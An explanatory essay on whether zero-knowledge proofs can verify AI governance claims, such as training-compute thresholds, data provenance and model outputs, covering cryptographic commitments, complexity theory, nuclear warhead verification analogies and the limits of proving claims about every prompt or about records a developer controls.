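# Zero-knowledge proofs for AI governance: what they can settle and what they cost

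## What a zero-knowledge proof is and why AI oversight might use one

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and it stayed mostly theoretical for about three decades, until it was used in cryptocurrencies. Zcash, for example, lets people make payments that strangers can confirm as valid without seeing the details. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) also mentions work on voting systems and on monitoring nuclear agreements. AI governance is a newer possible use. The proofs are appealing there because most of what an overseer needs to know about an AI system is in files that its developer will not hand over.

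### What overseers want to know, and why developers refuse

A language model is, mechanically, a very large formula. Text goes in as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and out comes a probability for every token that might follow. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the formula, of which a large model has hundreds of billions. Training is the search for good weights. The developer starts from random ones, runs the model over a batch of text, scores its predictions and shifts the weights a little in the direction that improves the score, and a large run repeats this up to millions of times. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write the usual score, called the loss, in a form that for plain text prediction comes down to

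$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the tokens of a text. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that actually came next. Inference is the use of the finished model: someone sends a prompt and the model, its weights now fixed, computes a reply.

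Both activities require arithmetic, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. Regulators like this unit because it can be counted. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk at around $10^{25}$ FLOP of training, and a US executive order set a similar threshold at $10^{26}$ until it was revoked in 2025. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that both rules rely on developers reporting their own figures and that there is no technical way to check them.

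A regulator or treaty inspector might want to verify how much compute a run used, which data went into it, what properties the model has, under what conditions it runs, and that certain operations did not take place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips that would support such claims. Customers have narrower concerns. A provider may quietly serve a smaller model than the one it advertises, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, or a company paid to train a model further on a client's data may skip some of the data.

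Developers refuse to let outsiders settle these questions by inspecting models and training data directly, and they have decent reasons. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the weights as central to an AI company's competitive advantage. Training data can contain private material, which a trained model may memorise and leak, so institutions have grounds to withhold both data and weights from auditors. The problem is worse between rival states, because an inspector who reads the other side's weights to verify a treaty has also acquired them.

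Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, break the difficulty into parts. Anyone who receives information can copy it and pass it on. The fact someone needs usually comes bundled with others. For example, a driver who shows her licence to prove her age also reveals her height and eye colour. The holder of a record can also edit it before showing it. The standard remedy is to have a trusted third party inspect the information on everyone's behalf, but that party then knows everything and needs oversight too.

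Bamberger and colleagues call this choice between disclosing too much and going unverified a "verification dilemma." They open with the case of TargetSmart, a campaign-data firm that showed its code and client information to a prospective investor under a non-disclosure agreement. TargetSmart later alleged in a court complaint that the investor represented its chief competitor and leaked the material to that competitor.

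### A hidden list with a public total

A small example shows how one might escape the dilemma. Suppose a developer trained a model across three data centres, which used 2, 3 and 4 units of compute, a unit being $10^{24}$ FLOP. The total of 9 units is just under the EU threshold. The developer will publish the total but wants to keep the split secret. The developer is called the prover and the regulator is called the verifier. The statement is the public claim, "the three committed numbers add up to 9". The witness is the secret data that makes the statement true, which here consists of the three numbers and some random ones introduced below.

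First the developer has to pin the numbers down without showing them. A commitment does this. It is a short fingerprint that fixes a body of data without revealing it, so that nobody can change the data later unnoticed. Bamberger and colleagues picture a locked box: the verifier holds the box, the prover keeps the key. One classic construction uses remainders. Everybody agrees on a prime $p$ and two public numbers $g$ and $h$. To commit to a number $m$, the developer draws a random $r$ and publishes the remainder of $g^m h^r$ on division by $p$. With $p = 23$, $g = 2$, $h = 3$ and the random draws 5, 7 and 3, this gives

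$$2^2 \cdot 3^5 \to 6, \qquad 2^3 \cdot 3^7 \to 16, \qquad 2^4 \cdot 3^3 \to 18.$$

The regulator receives the three commitments, 6, 16 and 18. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product of the commitments is a commitment to the total, and its key is the sum of the three random draws. The developer reveals that sum, $5 + 7 + 3 = 15$, and this single number is the proof. The regulator computes $6 \times 16 \times 18 = 1728$ and $2^9 \cdot 3^{15}$, finds that both leave remainder 3, and accepts.

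To cheat, the developer would need a second key that opens the same box on a different number. This is easy with numbers this small. The remainder of $2^1 \cdot 3^1$ is also 6, so the developer could falsely claim that the first data centre had used 1 unit. If the prime is hundreds of digits long, and $g$ and $h$ are chosen so that nobody knows which power of one gives the other, no known method can find a second key on an ordinary computer in a feasible time.

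What has the regulator learned about the split? Nothing, and there is a neat argument for this. Knowing only the total, the regulator could have forged the whole exchange alone, by picking two commitments and a final key at random and then solving for the third commitment that makes the check come out. Forged exchanges occur with exactly the same probabilities as real ones, so a real one cannot contain information that the regulator lacked. (The forgery is no use for fooling anybody else. A real developer puts its commitments on record first, and a full protocol also makes it prove that it holds the keys.)

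The scheme has one more gap, because exponents wrap around. Since $2^{11}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 23, a data centre that used 15 units would yield the same commitment as one that used 4, and a true total of 20 would look like 9. With a much larger prime, realistic positive numbers are too small to wrap around, but an enormous entry then behaves like a negative one and can cancel an overrun somewhere else. Cryptographers prevent this with a "range proof", which shows that each entry lies between zero and some ceiling, but whoever writes the statement to be proved has to include that requirement.

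### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

In general, a proof concerns a statement $x$ and a witness $w$, and $R$ is the set of pairs $(x, w)$ in which $w$ makes $x$ true. The statement is true if at least one such $w$ exists. In the audits that Liang and colleagues design, $x$ contains the model's architecture, a commitment to its weights, some test texts and a claimed score; $w$ contains the weights and all the intermediate values from running the model on those texts. A zero-knowledge proof consists of a procedure for the prover and a procedure for the verifier that together have three properties.

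Completeness concerns honest parties: if $x$ is true and both follow their procedures, the verifier accepts, with at most a vanishing chance of failure.

Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, whatever the prover does. "Negligible" means that as the protocol's security parameter $n$ (roughly the length of its keys) grows, this probability shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$.

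Zero knowledge protects the prover, even against a verifier who breaks the rules. For every such verifier, there must be an efficient procedure, called a simulator, that uses only the fact that $x$ is true to produce exchanges that nobody can feasibly tell apart from real ones. The regulator's forgery above is a simulator. Zero knowledge does not hide what the statement itself reveals. For example, a published total of 9 reveals that no data centre used more than 9.

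Many proofs are sound because the prover can't predict what the verifier will ask. Bamberger and colleagues adapt a story about a man who boasts that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. A mathematician pulls off a handful out of his sight and asks how many are missing. If the handful could hold anywhere from 1 to 100 needles, a bluffer has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing right once and a one in a million chance of guessing right three times in a row. The mathematician hears only a number that she could have counted herself.

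The prover's computing power also matters. In *Verifiable Computing*, Thaler distinguishes interactive proofs, which are sound against any prover, from arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. The hidden-list protocol is an argument, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find the second keys. A large quantum computer could find them too, which a treaty meant to last for decades should probably take into account. Xia and colleagues describe commitments built from hash functions (standard scrambling functions that turn any file into a short string) as plausibly safe against quantum attack.

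### Short proofs that anyone can check

A question-and-answer proof persuades only the person who asked the questions, because an onlooker cannot rule out that the two sides agreed on them beforehand. A developer would rather publish one proof that regulators, customers and foreign governments can all check. The usual way to produce one is the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, in which the prover computes each question by hashing its own earlier messages, so that it cannot choose questions to suit itself. Some proof systems also need a shared random string that both sides trust, and rival states would presumably have to generate it together.

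The result is a SNARK, or "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge", a proof that is short, quick to check and made without back-and-forth. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must possess a witness, not just show that one exists. The American standards body NIST gives the example of a claim that a public number $N$ is a valid signing key, where the witness is the pair of secret primes whose product is $N$. A zkSNARK is a SNARK that is also zero-knowledge. Other SNARKs need not hide anything, but Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) complain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the cryptocurrency business often say "ZK" when they mean only that a proof is compact. A developer who published a proof that was only compact could leak information about its weights.

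A commitment to a neural network has to cover billions of numbers at once. A single short fingerprint can commit the prover to a whole table of weights, and the prover can later open it at chosen positions without revealing the rest. In the textbook ideal, as lecture slides from MIT present it, a computation that takes time $T$ has a certificate that takes about $T$ to make and far less than $T$ to check. In practice, Xia and colleagues put checking at milliseconds to seconds, but making the proof at several orders of magnitude longer than the computation it certifies. The developer therefore does most of the computing, and a regulator with no graphics processors can check the claims of a company that has thousands.

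### What one could prove about a model

Researchers have built three kinds of proof for AI systems. A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. A proof of training shows that committed weights came from running a stated training procedure on committed data. An outcome certificate shows that a finished model reaches a stated score on chosen inputs, but not how the model was trained.

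These proofs suit different questions. In an example from Bluemke and colleagues, a user wants to know whether the predictions she receives come from the model that passed an audit. A proof of inference can show this, provided that the auditor recorded the commitment. A regulator who asks how much compute or what data went into a model needs a proof of training, because these are part of the history of its weights. A regulator who cares only whether the model refuses dangerous requests could use an outcome certificate, which takes no more work to produce for a longer training run. For such a certificate, the developer must commit to the weights before the auditor reveals the test inputs, as in Liang and colleagues' protocol; otherwise the developer could tune the model to pass.

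### The claim and its premises

People in the field come close to claiming that zero-knowledge proofs could in principle answer most questions of AI governance, and that the only obstacle is the overhead of producing them. A summary of *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website says the method is powerful enough to "emulate white-box access" to models and datasets, which would give the benefits of full access without directly inspecting them. In the summary's account, regulators specify the questions they want answered. *Beyond Training* (2026), which sorts governance mechanisms by readiness, places proofs of inference among those that still need research and development, but calls them "implementable in principle" and identifies the overhead of generating them as the obstacle for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues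 go further and argue that the high overhead of proving training comes from present designs and is not fundamental.

Cost is the part that engineers can measure, which may be why it gets most of the attention. But Bamberger and colleagues, who are enthusiasts, attach conditions of another sort. The data must be well defined, the parties must agree beforehand on the exact assertion, and something outside the proof must guarantee that the committed data match the real object in dispute. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, show that even the first step can fail, since a check that depends on an outside judgment or experiment has in general no zero-knowledge proof unless the source signs its answers. Spelled out, the claim needs four premises:

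1. The question can be written as a provable statement.
2. The committed records are true and complete.
3. The statement, once proved, answers the question.
4. The proof is affordable.

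## The argument that most governance questions can be proved

The first premise is that an overseer can write the question as a provable statement. Unlike most claims in AI governance, this premise is supported by a theorem.

### Claims with a checkable witness

In complexity theory, NP covers claims that a computer can check quickly given the right evidence, called a witness. Formally, a family of claims is in NP if there is a checking program $P$ such that every true claim $x$ has some witness $w$ with $P(x, w) = 1$, and no false claim has one. The length of $w$ and the running time of $P$ may grow only polynomially with the length $n$ of the claim, for example as $n^2$ or $n^3$ but not as $2^n$. Finding a witness may be infeasible, as it is when the witness is the secret primes behind a signing key. Bamberger and colleagues give the example of a claim that a particular encrypted record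 contains a number between 18 and 120, which could be used to prove that somebody is an adult. Here the witness is the decryption key.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991, first presented in 1986) that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, as long as one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most practical cryptography would be insecure without them, so the assumption is mild.

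Their method gives a zero-knowledge proof for one puzzle and derives all the others from it. The puzzle is to colour a set of dots, some of them joined by lines, using three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The prover claims to know such a colouring. In each round, it shuffles the three colours at random (every red becomes blue, say), writes each dot's new colour on a slip of paper and locks each slip in its own box. The verifier picks one line at random, the prover unlocks the boxes for the two dots it joins, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.

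If there is no valid colouring, at least one of the $m$ lines must be bad whatever the prover puts in the boxes, so each round catches the prover with probability at least $1/m$. After $m^2$ rounds the chance of escape is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{m^2} \le e^{-m}.$$

With ten lines and a hundred rounds, a cheating prover has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of going undetected. The verifier sees only a pair of different colours each round, and because the colours are reshuffled every time, it cannot piece the pairs together into a colouring. In the digital version, commitments replace the boxes.

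The zero-knowledge proof for this puzzle extends to every claim in NP because the puzzle is NP-complete. A mechanical translation turns any claim in NP into a pattern of dots and lines that has a valid colouring exactly when the claim is true, and it also turns a witness into a colouring. This works because a computer's run breaks down into tiny logical steps, and a small cluster of dots can imitate each one. Colouring dots would be an impractical way to audit a language model, and modern proof systems use far more direct translations, but the theorem establishes that such proofs are possible. The prover's work is also polynomial once it has the witness.

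The claim "this committed program, run on this committed input, produced this output" is in NP, with the program, the input and a record of the intermediate steps as the witness. Running a neural network is a computation of this kind, and so is training one. But if the claim spells out the length of the run in full, a check as long as the run itself may count as "quick", so the theorem doesn't establish whether proving a large training run would take a day or a millennium.

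The optimists' case is more or less Goldreich's judgment, which Bamberger and colleagues quote from a 2001 textbook, that "almost all statements one may wish to prove in practice" can be encoded as claims in NP.

### Who brought the theorem to oversight

Legal scholars made this argument before most AI researchers did. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) considers public authorities that use secret software to make decisions, such as which tax returns to audit. Publishing the software would show tax cheats which warning signs to avoid, and it would not prove that the published code was the code that ran. The paper argues that the public needs at least "procedural regularity", meaning that the authority applies the same rule to everybody and fixed that rule before it knew whom it would affect.

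In this scheme, the authority publishes separate commitments to its rule, a person's data and the outcome. It then proves in zero knowledge that applying the rule to the data gives that outcome. Because the commitment to the rule stays the same from case to case, anyone can confirm, without reading the rule, that the authority applied the same one each time. A court can later order the authority to open the commitments.

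Random choices need extra care because an official could rerun a lottery until a favoured applicant won, and the code and the list of winners would both look proper. Kroll and colleagues, who use the US Diversity Visa Lottery as their case study, propose computing all the random choices from one short seed. The seed combines values that no single party controls, such as a number the applicant writes on the form and a value the authority committed to long before. The draw then becomes an ordinary reproducible computation. With the same method, the theorem can cover AI, even though training starts from random weights and chatbots pick their words partly at random.

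*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the idea to secret surveillance orders. Judges, police and companies commit to their actions and then argue in zero knowledge that these were consistent with one another. Bamberger and colleagues apply it more widely, to identity checks, business deals, government algorithms and trade-secret lawsuits. In one of their examples, an employer proves to its staff, without disclosing anyone's salary, that it pays men and women equitably.

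Garg and colleagues applied the argument to AI regulation. In the slides of a 2024 talk, *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, they write the statement as $f(w) = x$, where only the witness $w$ is secret, and add that $f$ can be any function, including the training of a model. They object that companies pay their own human auditors, and that a certificate for a model does not show that customers get answers from that model. Audited balance sheets avoid the second problem because every reader sees the same one. Garg and colleagues propose a chain of proofs instead. Policharla (2024), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, summarises the chain as proving that the training data have certain statistical properties, that the model was trained on those data, and that the same model answered every query.

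The claim that proofs can emulate white-box access rests on this chain. The group built it for logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model than a neural network, but I expect the idea to carry over in principle, since the theorem does not depend on how complicated $f$ is.

The word "emulate" is still too strong. An auditor with real access can browse, notice something odd and follow it up. Kroll and colleagues describe how testers read a program's code to work out which inputs are worth trying. A zero-knowledge proof settles a question chosen in advance and, by design, reveals nothing that would suggest other questions.

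### One rule, line by line

The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP is a good rule to translate into a provable claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar limit, "fewer than X operations", as an example of a technical rule. Suppose a developer claims that one declared run stayed below the threshold.

The public part of the statement consists of a commitment $C_D$ to the training data, a commitment $C_\theta$ to the finished weights, the training procedure $F$, a price list $\kappa$ that gives the FLOP count of each training step, and the limit itself. The witness consists of the data $D$, a random seed $s$, the weights $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ after each of the $T$ steps, and the keys to the commitments. The checking program outputs 1 if all of these conditions hold:

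1. $C_D$ opens to $D$ and $C_\theta$ opens to $\theta_T$. Otherwise the developer could prove something true about a different model.
2. $\theta_0 = \text{Init}(s)$, meaning that the run began from fresh random weights. Otherwise the developer could take a model that it had nearly finished elsewhere and count only the last stretch.
3. $\theta_t = F(\theta_{t-1}, D_t)$ for every step $t$, where $D_t$ is the batch of data for that step. Otherwise the record could belong to some cheaper run.
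4. $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \kappa(F, D_t) < 10^{25}$, added up in ordinary whole numbers so that the total cannot wrap around.

A computer can check each condition mechanically, so the statement is in NP and the theorem applies.

Nearly all the work is in proving condition 3, since the arithmetic is simple. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights reaches the limit at roughly 24 trillion tokens. Anyone who trusted the developer's figures for weights and tokens could check this on a calculator. The proof is useful because it ties those figures to the actual weights.

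Before a developer can prove how much computing a training run used, a regulator has to decide how to count operations and what belongs to the run. Chips often compute the same intermediate values twice to save memory, and Baker and colleagues list duplicated operations among the complications of compute accounting. The regulator must choose whether to include the second computation, an abandoned first attempt, and the computing used to write artificial training text. However well the regulator drafts the statement to be proved, it covers only the run that the developer declared.

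### Governance questions by logical form

Other questions translate less well, and what matters is their logical form more than their subject.

| Logical form | Governance question | Possible witness |
|---|---|---|
| One computation | Did the audited model produce this reply? | The weights and intermediate values |
| One computation | Did these weights come from this procedure and these data? | The data, the seed and the weights at every step |
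| One computation | Did the authority apply its committed rule to this applicant? | The rule and the applicant's data |
| Number | Did the declared run stay under $10^{25}$ FLOP? | The training record |
| Number | Does the model score below a set limit on a given hazard test? | The weights and the computed answers |
| Number | Does every age group supply a tenth of the faces in the dataset? | The labelled dataset |
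| Exclusion from a finite dataset | Is a given book absent from the training data? | The whole dataset |
| Every possible input | Is there no prompt that gets nerve-agent instructions out of the model? | None known in general |
| Every possible input | Is there no applicant whose credit score would change with their gender? | None known in general |
| The world | Did the developer carry out no other large run? | None in the developer's files |
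| The world | Did the people in the training photographs consent? | At best, signed statements from those people |

For the first seven questions, the developer or authority already has the witness, because it did the computing or keeps the data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) matches kinds of proof to six stages in the life of a model, from the raw data through training and use to "unlearning", the removal of particular data from a finished model. Commitments link the stages, so that the output of one can be shown to be the input of the next. Nobody had built the whole chain when the paper was written.

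A developer can prove that a book is not in its dataset, even though this is a claim about every item, because the list of items is finite and the developer has it. A shortcut is to commit to the fingerprints of all the documents in sorted order, prove that they are sorted, and then prove that two neighbouring entries fall on either side of where the book's fingerprint would be. This method detects only exact copies of the book.

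Proofs fail on the questions about the world for a different reason. No calculation on the developer's files can settle these questions unless an outside party signs a statement about the facts, as Chiesa and colleagues require. Even then, the developer proves only that the signature is valid.

### Why "no prompt produces X" is hard

A claim that no prompt produces X resembles a claim that a dataset excludes an item, except that the list of possible prompts is far too long to write down. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ prompts of ten tokens. The opposite claim, that some prompt does produce X, is an NP claim, with the prompt as its witness. Red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, routinely produce such witnesses, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

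Some claims of the form "no input triggers this output" probably have no short witness. A neural network can imitate any logical circuit, so claims of this form include every claim that a logical formula has no solution. If all of those had short witnesses, NP would equal co-NP, the class of claims whose *falsehood* has a short witness. Most complexity theorists strongly doubt this, though nobody has disproved it.

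Kroll and colleagues appeal to Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of behaviour for all programs. The theorem applies to programs that may run forever. A model with a fixed limit on prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, and one could in principle try them all, so the obstacle for a single model is the number of prompts to try.

A short proof may still exist for a particular system. Engineers have written aircraft software and an operating-system kernel so that they could prove facts about the code's behaviour on every input. A computer can check such a proof, so it can serve as a witness, and a developer who had one could prove in zero knowledge that it exists. If a developer puts a filter after its model that deletes one forbidden string, for example, the proof that the string never gets out concerns only the filter. But nerve-agent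 instructions can be worded in many ways, and nobody knows how to write a comparable proof about what a large trained network will output.

### Interactive proofs for larger classes

In theory, interaction can do better than a written witness. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of two networks of dots and lines, and the claim that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. With 50 dots there are about $3 \times 10^{64}$ relabellings, and nobody knows a short witness that works for every such pair. The verifier can instead secretly pick one of the two networks, scramble its labels and ask the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If one is a relabelling of the other, the prover can only guess, and its chance of being right in all twenty rounds of a twenty-round test is about one in a million. A longer version of the protocol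 is also zero-knowledge.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, showed how far this goes: every claim that a computer could decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took, has an interactive proof. Claims about every prompt of a given length are among them. The idea is to count the bad prompts. Write a prompt as $n$ bits, and let $g$ be a polynomial that equals 1 on prompts that produce X and 0 on the others. (The real construction adds variables for the model's intermediate values.) The claim becomes

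$$\sum_{b_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{b_n \in \{0,1\}} g(b_1, \dots, b_n) = 0,$$

in remainders modulo a prime larger than the number of prompts. The prover sends a polynomial $g_1(t)$, which is supposed to be the same sum with the first bit replaced by $t$. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 0$, picks a random number $r_1$ and challenges the prover to justify the value $g_1(r_1)$ in the same way, with one variable fewer. After $n$ rounds nothing remains to add up, and the verifier computes $g(r_1, \dots, r_n)$ once for itself. A prover who lied at the start has to keep lying, and will almost certainly be caught at the end.

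The verifier's work is manageable, but the prover has to add up half of all the cases to send its first honest message. For ten-token prompts, a machine that tested $10^{18}$ prompts a second, far faster than any real computer could run a large model, would need over a thousand trillion times the age of the universe. No known method avoids this kind of search for networks in general. In the NP cases, the developer has the witness from work it has already done, whereas here nobody has done the work. A developer that could do it would learn whether its own model was safe.

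### What the public statement gives away

Bamberger and colleagues stress that the checking program is part of the public statement, so zero knowledge does not hide it. In the FLOP example, the public part includes $F$, and with it the model's architecture, the batch sizes and the schedule of weight adjustments. Closed developers guard this sort of know-how. Meta would lose much less, because it has published the architecture of its Llama models.

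A developer can move these secrets into the witness. It commits to its recipe, and the public program becomes a general interpreter that runs the committed recipe, so outsiders learn little beyond the maximum length of the run. Kroll and colleagues treat the authority's secret rule in a similar way. But the proof then takes more computation, and the statement it proves can be worthless. "Some committed recipe turned the committed data into these weights" is true even of a recipe that copies finished weights out of the data file. The overseer therefore has to set conditions on the recipe, and every published condition reveals a little of what the developer wanted to hide.

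The questions themselves also reveal information. An inspector who demands proof that a run did not use a particular technique tells every other developer that the technique is worth investigating. The answers also accumulate, so twenty yes-or-no proofs about well-chosen thresholds narrow a secret number to about a millionth of its original range, even though each proof is perfectly zero-knowledge on its own. An agreement that allows repeated questions would need to limit their number.

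### What "most" counts

For seven of the eleven questions in the table, the prover already holds a witness. The examples were chosen to show variety, though, so this is weak evidence that most governance questions can be proved. Baker and colleagues offer the optimists a better argument. They observe that much of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule, because a verifier has to find out which models, data and code somebody used and then run the desired tests on them. If so, most verification concerns claims about particular computations, which the theorem covers.

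The argument is weaker when questions are weighted by importance. Baker and colleagues justify international rules by citing dangers that include easier access to weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI. Ruling out any prompt that would get a model to explain how to build such a weapon requires a claim about every possible input, and whether a rival has a secret project is a question about the world.

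Legislators could also increase the share of governance questions that can be proved by writing more thresholds like the FLOP limit. Kroll and colleagues point out that laws are often imprecise on purpose, which leaves room for argument about what they require. Replacing "adequate safety" with a test score would make the rule provable without making any model safer.

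## Whether the committed records are true and complete

Even for a rule as simple as the $10^{25}$ FLOP limit, a proof covers only the records the developer committed to. A commitment fixes a string of bits but doesn't show where the bits came from, when they were written, or what the developer left out, so the records can be false or incomplete even when every proof is valid.

A proof can be valid even if the committed records are false. A company might commit to a million photographs, each with a label recording that the person in it agreed to its use in training, and prove that all million labels read "yes", even though a contractor filled them in without asking anyone. Records can also be created after the fact. After an accident, a developer could make up the log of a safety test that it should have run before release, commit to the log and prove that the logged scores were good enough.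 Finally, records can be incomplete. A developer that trained two models could declare only the smaller run and truthfully prove that this run stayed under the limit.

### Warheads and the trusted reference

Arms control is a close comparison, because physicists have built a zero-knowledge proof for nuclear warheads and know its limits fairly precisely. Under a disarmament treaty, inspectors would need to confirm that the objects a state hands over for dismantling are real warheads, since the state could otherwise hand over fakes and keep the weapons. They would have to do this without learning anything about the design. The older solution is an "information barrier", a device that measures the object but displays only a green or red light. Both sides find it hard to trust, because the state could tamper with the electronics and the inspectors could use them to spy.

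Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain their alternative with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, and for each pair she pours the same large random number of marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, and the random filling hides what that number was. If Alice had prepared one uneven pair, there would be a one in ten chance that Bob didn't check it.

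The three researchers' later version, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), uses neutrons. A beam passes through the object and leaves an image on a bank of detectors. The state loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of the image a genuine warhead would leave. If the object is genuine, the negative and the image add up to the same count at every detector, the count an unobstructed beam would give. The inspectors could have predicted this uniform result, so they learn nothing from it.

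The state might try to pair a fake warhead with the negative of a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes with which object, and they include a reference warhead that they already believe to be real. With $n$ objects in total, the state does best to present $n-1$ identical fakes, $n-1$ matching negatives and one genuine negative. It then needs the genuine negative to land on the reference, which happens one time in $n$. If $\beta$ is the chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed, the state escapes with probability at most

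$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

or 0.19 for ten objects and $\beta = 0.1$. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a hood. They could confirm an object identical to the reference without learning its layout, and could pick out objects that differed from it significantly.

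All of this establishes only that the objects are alike. If the reference is a fake and the other nine are copies of it, every negative matches every object and the inspectors accept all ten. Reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories pointed out that the method compares an object with one that inspectors have already accepted as a warhead by other means. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) treats the authenticity of the reference as an open question whose answer requires classified knowledge of who has had custody of the stockpile. The comparison technique has since improved, but the scheme in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) still starts from a previously authenticated "golden copy". Inspectors could test for agreed properties instead of using a reference,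 such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but then the state would know exactly which substitutes would pass.

The most promising answers rely on a state's interest in having weapons that work, not on the physics. Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors choose a missile in active service and take the reference from it. Princeton University's account of the project describes a variant without any single reference, in which inspectors measure a large set of warheads, including some they picked from deployed missiles. At least some deployed warheads must be real, so if all the measured objects are identical, all are real.

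### Where the data came from

A developer's dataset has no equivalent of the missile in active service, but its sources can sometimes authenticate it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry standards group, publishes the C2PA format, in which a camera signs each photograph together with details such as the time and place. Creators can also add a flag stating whether they consent to AI training. A developer could then prove in zero knowledge that every photograph in its committed dataset carries a valid signature from an approved camera and a flag that permits training.

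Cropping or resizing a photograph invalidates the camera's signature. Either the editing software signs the new version, and everyone has to trust the software, or the developer proves that the new version is a permitted edit of a signed original. An early system for such proofs, PhotoProof, took 306 seconds for an image 128 pixels square. Balan and colleagues report later work that proves redactions of ultra-high-definition images in under a second, so proving time is no longer much of an obstacle for this step.

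A valid signature does not make a record true. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a forged image on a screen. A consent flag records the choice of whoever holds the signing key, who may be the photographer rather than the person photographed. Most text on the web has no signature.

Signed sources also have to connect to the model people end up using, which the chain of commitments from data to answers is meant to ensure. At each stage, the developer proves that it checked the previous stage's commitments, did that stage's work and committed to the new outputs. Balan and colleagues prefer a chain to a single proof because the developer would otherwise have to prove the training again for every answer, and because a proof system that suits training may not suit inference.

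Two links were missing when Balan and colleagues wrote in 2025. One would connect the raw data to the training set. Developers discard duplicates, filter out unwanted material and convert what remains into arrays of numbers. The filter is often itself an AI model, so a proof of honest filtering may need a proof of inference for every item, and a compressed image has to be decompressed inside the proof. Balan and colleagues knew of only one scheme that proved even two standard mathematical transformations of this sort. Without this link, a developer could prove that all its raw photographs have consent flags and that it trained on a certain committed array, even if the array contained different photographs.

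The other gap is between training and use. To connect a proof of training with a proof of inference, the developer has to show that both concern the same weights. This is awkward because proof systems round a model's fractional weights to whole numbers in different ways, so one model can turn into two different lists of integers. The ZKAudit system covers both training and inference and links them directly, which suggests that engineering can close the gap.

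A third weakness appears when a developer removes someone's data from a finished model. In the first system for proving such removals, the person has to check after every later update that the data has not come back, and cannot confirm that customers are getting answers from the corrected model. Balan and colleagues suggest that regulators could do this monitoring on people's behalf.

Even a chain of proofs without gaps doesn't reveal whether the original data are false. If the photographs' consent labels are invented, the developer can still prove that an answer came from a model trained by the stated procedure on the labelled photographs.

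### When the developer wrote the records

Timing is the easiest of the three problems to fix, provided that someone plans for it. If a regulator receives a commitment on 1 March, the records behind it existed by 1 March. To show that a record is no older than some date, a developer can include in it a number that nobody could have known earlier, such as the result of that day's public lottery. A developer that commits only after an inspector asks shows very little about when its records were made.

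Training records need more care, because a developer may have both the motive and the computing power to forge them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers a developer that knows the true history of a set of weights and would pay more than the cost of the original run to invent a false history. The crudest forgery is to claim that the weights were the random starting point, before any training. Subtler forgeries have already defeated some published methods in which a verifier repeats a few stretches of training and compares the results. A zero-knowledge proof of every step would leave fewer opportunities to cheat, but it would show only that the committed data lead to these weights, not that the chips processed those data. Shavit thinks it plausible that a second convincing history would be very hard to construct, but nobody has proved this.

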